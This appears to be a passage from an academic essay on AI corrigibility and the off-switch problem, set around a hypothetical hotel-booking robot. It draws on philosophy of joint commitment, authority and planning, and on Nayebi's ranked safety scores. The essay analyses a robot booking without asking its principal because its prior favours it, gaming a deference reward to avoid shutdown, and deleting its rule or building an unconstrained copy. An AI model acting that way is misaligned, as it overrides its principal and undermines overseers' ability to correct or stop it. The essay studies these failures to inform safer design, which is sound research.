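Rob now has an instruction to ask before every booking, but it also has a reason not to ask, because each question lowers the payoff by 1.55 according to its own prior.

Whether Rob asks Alice before booking depends on what it means to have a part in a plan. Rob's part could be whatever its latest search for the best plan assigns it, so that the part changes whenever its beliefs do. The circumspect team reasoner works this way, and it books without asking once it takes Alice's error rate into account. Alternatively, Rob's part could be a binding role, which Rob keeps to even when a new search would assign it a different one. Only a binding role would make Rob ask here.

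Gold and Sugden touch on this when they say that having an intention seems to imply not reasoning again, or at least having a default plan that one revises only in special circumstances. This leaves open which circumstances qualify. Philosophers who study joint commitment, authority and planning have more detailed answers.

### A commitment that one party cannot cancel

In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, the philosopher Margaret Gilbert (2009) imagines two people, Queenie and Rom, walking to a nearby town to shop. Halfway there, Queenie announces that she isn't going any further. Rom is likely to think that she can't just decide that. If she had asked whether he minded, he would have reacted differently.

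Gilbert explains Rom's reaction by saying that he and Queenie have a joint commitment. People create one when each openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the others, and all of them know this has happened. Each then owes the others the actions the commitment requires, and the others have the standing to demand those actions or rebuke someone who fails to perform them. A person can drop a personal intention at will, but because the parties create a joint commitment together, they can only cancel it together, unless they have agreed otherwise.

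R can't make such a commitment in the off-switch game. None of its three moves expresses readiness for anything, and H can't propose a plan before R moves. We could add an earlier round in which Alice proposes the rule and Rob answers "Agreed." But Gilbert requires people to actually have the readiness they express, and it is unclear what would count as readiness in a machine that only maximizes expected payoff. The game's payoffs also leave out what the players owe each other. If we lowered Rob's payoff for breaking its word, Rob would weigh this penalty against the 1.55 it expects to gain, and whether it did its part would again depend on a calculation.

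Even between people, a joint commitment does not guarantee action. In another of Gilbert's examples, Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill, and each privately decides to stop halfway. Gilbert thinks they still share the intention to reach the top, since neither has raised the matter with the other. She also says a commitment settles what someone ought to do only if all else is equal. Two people with a joint commitment to do something evil owe it to each other to do their parts, but neither ought to do so, all things considered. Rob could accept that it owes Alice a question before booking and still conclude that it ought to book without asking, because booking is better for her.

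If the commitment does bind Rob, that also raises a problem, because it would bind Alice too. She would need Rob's agreement to change the plan, but an off switch is meant to let her change it when Rob disagrees. Gilbert's account allows a way around this, since Queenie could have got Rom to agree, before they set out, that she could stop whenever she liked. Alice would need a similar agreement that let her release or redirect Rob but did not let Rob release itself.

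### Instructions that replace one's own judgment

An agreement that gives only one party the right to change the plan resembles authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. Part of his answer is the pre-emption thesis, which Himma quotes in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*. According to this thesis, an authority's directive should replace some of a person's other reasons rather than be added to all of them. Raz calls a reason not to act on certain other reasons an "exclusionary reason." Moore's *Requiem for a Concept* describes how Raz used this idea from 1975 onward to explain law, authority and promising.

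Whether Alice's instruction adds to Rob's reasons or replaces one of them affects what Rob does. Suppose Rob adds the instruction to its other reasons with a weight of 5. It then asks about an ordinary hotel, where asking lowers the expected payoff by only 1.55. For a wedding venue with values ten times as large, from −100 to 900, asking would lower the expected payoff by 15.5, and Rob would book without asking. With large enough stakes, the loss from asking would exceed any fixed weight Rob gave the instruction. If the instruction instead replaced Rob's own estimate of the booking's value, the size of the stakes would make no difference.

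The model gives R no way to set a reason aside. Everything R believes about U_a enters the expected value of each move, and R chooses the move with the highest value. Once Rob has asked, Alice's refusal replaces its judgment, but only because the refusal stops the booking. Before it asks, nothing prevents Rob from acting on its own estimate.

Rob might also reject Alice's authority. On Raz's view, an authority is normally justified if people would better comply with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by judging for themselves. Rob and Alice agree that the relevant reason is Alice's benefit. But by Rob's prior, she is better off if it judges for itself, so her instruction fails this test, although it passes if the hotels are really worth between −40 and 60. The pre-emption thesis covers how Rob should treat a legitimate instruction, but Rob needs its prior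 to decide whether the instruction is legitimate.

### Plans that resist reconsideration

The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons why we make plans instead of deciding everything at the last moment. Deliberation takes time and effort, which we may not have when we need to act, and plans let us coordinate with other people and with our own later actions. We would lose both benefits if we kept reconsidering our plans, so it can be reasonable to follow through on an intention that we would have dropped if we had reconsidered it.

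Suppose someone has decided to go to the theater and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than she expected. If she reconsidered, she might choose a concert instead. But reconsidering would take time and might upset other arrangements, so she may do better to buy the ticket without thinking further. She usually relies on habit rather than deliberation to settle whether to reconsider. Bratman judges such habits by how well they serve a person's desires in the long run, including by making her reliable enough for others to plan with.

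But a reasonable habit can give the wrong answer in a particular case. Bratman says that a person has to reconsider her plan if it is obvious to her that changing it would be worth the trouble, unless she has a special reason to distrust her own judgment.

Rob's is one of these obvious cases. Calculation takes R no time or effort in the model, and Rob has already found that booking is better by 1.55. If working this out had lowered the payoff by 2, Rob would have done better to ask out of habit. Even with that loss of 2, Rob should still reconsider before booking the wedding venue, where 15.5 is at stake.

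Rob might have a special reason to distrust its judgment, since its prior could be wrong. A person may think "I shouldn't trust myself on this" without working out how much to discount her opinion, but R can represent this doubt only as another probability. If Rob thought there was a 30% chance that the hotels were really worth between −40 and 60, asking would have a higher expected value than booking, and Rob would ask without needing a role. If it put the chance at 10%, it would still book.

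### The charge of rule-worship

Bratman's exception responds to an objection J. J. C. Smart raised against rule utilitarianism, the view that we should follow the rules with the best consequences. Suppose the best rule is to keep promises, but breaking a promise made to a dying person on a desert island would do more good. Smart accuses a rule utilitarian who keeps the promise anyway of "superstitious rule-worship." If she accepts the rule only because of its consequences, she has no obvious reason to ignore the consequences here.

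The objection applies to Rob, which is supposed to ask because asking is good for Alice, but which estimates that this particular question is bad for her. Hinchman (2017), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, raises the same difficulty for any intention. If someone would abandon her plan on thinking again, it is hard to see how following through can be rational for her. Hinchman answers that people understand their lives partly as stories and expect their later selves to be swept along by those stories. R's model contains nothing like this.

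The philosopher Edward McClennen thinks a rational agent can be "resolute" and carry out a plan because adopting it was worthwhile, even if it now prefers to do something else. He adapts an example from Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin will make you ill but do no lasting harm. You will receive the money before the time comes to drink, so you will then have no reason to drink. If you can foresee this at midnight, it is hard to see how you could form the intention. A resolute agent forms it, receives the money and drinks. Bratman rejects this, because by the afternoon drinking would obviously do you no good.

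Resoluteness alone wouldn't make Rob ask. The person in Kavka's story wants, at least at midnight, to be someone who will drink. But Rob's prior counts against asking from the start, so it has no earlier resolution to keep.

Alice could give it a reason to make one. Suppose she can inspect Rob's program first and will use Rob only if it is really going to ask. Under its prior, Rob expects a payoff of 38.45 per booking if she uses it and 0 if she doesn't. If Rob is resolute and can adjust its program beforehand, it adopts the rule and keeps it. If it plans to agree and then book without asking, it fails the inspection. The role would then bind a calculating robot for reasons the robot itself accepts, but only if Alice can read Rob's dispositions as reliably as the billionaire's machine reads intentions.

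Bratman later looked for a position between resoluteness and always following one's current preferences. Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, summarizes this as his "No-Regret theory." Roughly, an agent should stick to a plan if it would later regret having given it up. This gives someone tempted by a second dessert a reason to keep to her plan of having only one, if she knows she would regret the second tomorrow. But Rob expects a higher average payoff if it books without asking, so it does not expect to regret giving up a plan to defer.

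### The designer's choice

Whether or not Rob would be rational to keep its role, a designer can ask which robot to build. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, calls this kind of inquiry "constructive decision theory." It studies how we want artificial agents to behave and how to create agents that behave that way. The better-known branches of decision theory study how agents actually behave and how rational agents would behave.

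Bratman made the same distinction in 1992. He conjectured that someone designing an intelligent machine could choose the policy of reconsideration that works best in the long run and build it in, with no exception for obvious cases. Smart's objection concerns a person who accepts a rule because of its consequences and then ignores the consequences of an act, whereas here the designer would judge the rule and the machine would only follow it.

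The designer has to choose before knowing whether Rob's prior is right. If p is her probability that the hotels are really worth between −40 and 60, the earlier gain of 6.7 and loss of 1.55 make the binding role worth

6.7p − 1.55(1 − p)

This is the source of the 19% threshold. At a probability of 25%, the role adds about 0.51 per booking on average.

The threshold depends on how reliable Alice is. The table extends the calculation to other error rates.

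| Alice's error rate | Loss if Rob's prior is right | Gain if it is wrong | Role pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.32 | 7.48 | 4% |
| 5% | 1.55 | 6.70 | 19% |
| 10% | 3.60 | 5.40 | 40% |
| 20% | 7.70 | 2.80 | 73% |

If Alice is careful, the designer is therefore justified in giving Rob the role of deferring to her, even if the designer trusts Rob's prior a great deal. If she answers wrongly a fifth of the time, the role is justified only if the designer thinks the prior is probably wrong.

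A designer could add an exception that lets Rob skip the question when booking is obviously better, but Bratman notes that the designer would have to judge such a clause by its consequences too. This exception would make the role useless, because Rob would use its own prior to decide what is obvious and would skip every question. An exception for rooms under a fixed price would be safer because Rob's opinion of the room does not affect the price.

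The designer could also review the role later. If Rob's prior is right, Alice should approve about 86% of its proposals, allowing for her mistakes. If the true range is −40 to 60, she should approve about 59%. Over 20 questions, that is about 17 approvals in the first case and 12 in the second. If the prior is right, the 20 questions will have lowered the total payoff by about 31, but the designer can then let Rob stop asking.

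This makes the role instrumental for the designer. She compares expected payoffs with and without it, much as R does when calculating Δ, so the individual reading explains her choice well. The team reading can explain it too, because she is looking for the best combination of Rob's program and Alice's answers.

Neither explanation applies to Rob's own calculation, which still favours booking. If Rob learned that the designer installed the role because she was worried about a wrong prior, it might conclude that its prior is right. A robot able to reason about its own design could then raise Smart's objection itself. It would also calculate that deleting the rule, or building a second robot without it, would gain 1.55 per booking. The role therefore has to govern those choices as well as the bookings.

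### Ranking deference above the task

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* contains a detailed proposal for building in such a role. It gives the robot five separate scores, ranked from most to least important:

1. **Deference**: 1 for waiting, and −1 for acting at once or switching itself off.
2. **Access to the switch**: 0 if the robot's move leaves its estimate of whether the switch works unchanged, and less otherwise.
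3. **Truthfulness**: 1 if everything the robot tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. **Caution**: 0 if the robot's move leaves its ability to achieve various other goals unchanged, and less otherwise. This discourages irreversible effects.
5. **The task**: the value of the outcome to the human, which must lie between −B and B.

The robot maximizes a weighted sum of these scores. The weights have to be far enough apart that no gain lower down can compensate for a failure to defer. If α₁ to α₅ are the weights, in the same order, the condition for deference is

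α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

Two more conditions protect truthfulness and caution in the same way. Switch access needs no further condition because waiting never disables the switch.

In the hotel case, let B be 100 and suppose the caution score is always either 0 or −1. Weights of 403, 203, 202, 201 and 1 then meet all the conditions. If Rob waits, its total is at least 403 − 202 − 201 − 100 = −100, even with a lie, the full caution penalty and the worst possible room. If it doesn't wait, its total is at most −403 + 202 + 100 = −101. Rob therefore waits whatever it believes about the room. The 1.55 it expects to lose by waiting still counts, but waiting raises the deference part of its total by 806.

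Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, such a robot following any optimal policy waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids unnecessary side effects. It pursues the task within those limits. The proof doesn't depend on what the robot and the human each know or on how often the human errs, so it covers the case in which Neth's Rob stops asking.

Under the rules of the game, the human's refusal automatically turns the robot off. The theorem therefore shows that the robot will ask, but not that it would obey a refusal that was only a message.

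R can also lose less by always asking if it ranks truthfulness highly. In the File Deletion Game, always asking is worth 2 instead of 1 if R truthfully says which kind of code it has, because H can then approve only the code that works.

Deference does not guarantee a good result for the human. In Nayebi's counterexample, acting is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The robot defers perfectly, and the human gets −2. To prove that she gets at least 0 on average, Nayebi adds two of Carey and Everitt's conditions, that she is vigilant and that shutdown is not expected to do harm. If Alice presses the wrong button 5% of the time, she isn't fully vigilant, but she still gains in both versions of the hotel case.

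### Where the ranking can fail

A designer would probably have to train a robot to approximate these scores. Nayebi shows that the probability of a failure in one round is then at most a constant times the combined error in the learned scores and in planning. With the weights above, the constant is 7/3, so the bound is uninformative once the combined error reaches about 0.43, on a scale where a room can be worth 100. Wider gaps between the weights would lower the constant, but they would also make a mistake in the deference score matter more, because the robot would multiply that score by a larger weight.

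Thornley doubts that training can provide this kind of assurance. He considers training an agent to dislike manipulating its shutdown button and points out that "manipulating" is a complicated concept. Researchers cannot yet predict or explain much of what AI systems do, so he sees no way to be confident that the dislike would be general and strong enough.

Giving the robot points for deference causes a different problem when it makes many decisions. Take the ten hotels again, where a refusal turns Rob off for good, and suppose it expects Alice to refuse the first and approve the other nine. If it asks about the first, it gets one point for deference and is switched off. If it books the first without asking and then asks about the rest, it gets −1 + 9 = 8 points. With the weights above, this difference far outweighs the other scores, so Rob bypasses Alice in order to defer to her more often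 later. (The example is not in the paper, and it assumes that Rob earns no points for deference after shutdown.)

Nayebi's theorem for many rounds excludes this case by requiring each safety margin to be larger than anything the robot could gain in later rounds. This is very restrictive. According to the proof, the weights alone can meet this requirement only if the discount factor, the value of a reward next round relative to the same reward now, is below 1/3 at best. Even that bound appears too generous, because raising the weight on caution means also raising the three weights above it, which makes later rounds more valuable. Together, the conditions require a discount factor below 1/11. For robots with higher discount factors, the paper suggests clipping rewards, which limits how much later rounds can matter.

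Thornley proves a related result about agents that can compare any two outcomes, have consistent preferences and care at least a little about the future. In some situations, such an agent will give up some success at its task now to control whether someone presses the shutdown button later, and a more patient agent will give up more.

A designer could avoid the ten-hotel problem by making the role a limit on what Rob can do instead of a source of points. If Rob's program can only book a room that Alice has approved, Rob can't exchange one unapproved booking for nine approved ones. Carey's hard-coded compliance works like this for shutdown commands. The designer would still have to make sure Rob couldn't change the program or get another machine to make the booking.

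### A team role or only a rule

Rob gets a large reward for waiting that is worth nothing to Alice, so its ranked scores no longer match her payoffs and the two are not playing an assistance game. Rob is an individual maximizing its own payoff, and waiting is its best move whatever Alice does. It would also wait if lightning, rather than Alice, decided whether the booking went ahead. Neither the individual reading nor team reasoning gives a robot a reason to do that, since the individual reading gives it no reason to wait for lightning and a team reasoner has no reason to treat lightning as a partner.

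The scores also differ from Raz's replacing reasons. Some of Raz's critics think that exclusionary reasons are ordinary reasons with a great deal of weight, and Nayebi's robot fits their description. The two accounts predict the same behaviour as long as no task is worth more than B. If the designer sets B at 100 and Rob later faces a decision it values at 1,000, the 806 it gains by waiting may not be enough to make it defer, while a reason that replaced Rob's estimate would still bind it.

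A team role normally depends on what the other members do. Under Alice's plan, Rob might have to ask her, wait until morning if she is asleep, and ignore a child who has picked up her phone. A designer could write all of this into Rob's rules, and its behaviour would then match the plan. But by Gold and Sugden's test, an intention is collective because of the reasoning that produced it. If Alice decided on the rule by asking what she and Rob should do together, she reasoned as a member of a team, but Rob did not, and it has a part in her plan much as an alarm clock does.

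Rob could still reason as a team member about whatever the rule leaves open. It has to choose which hotel to propose and what to tell Alice about it, and the best choice may depend on how she interprets its message. Nayebi's robot takes the human's way of responding as given and picks the truthful message that works best with it. A team reasoner would look for the best combination of message and interpretation, as in the office-supplies game, and could do so without reconsidering whether to ask.
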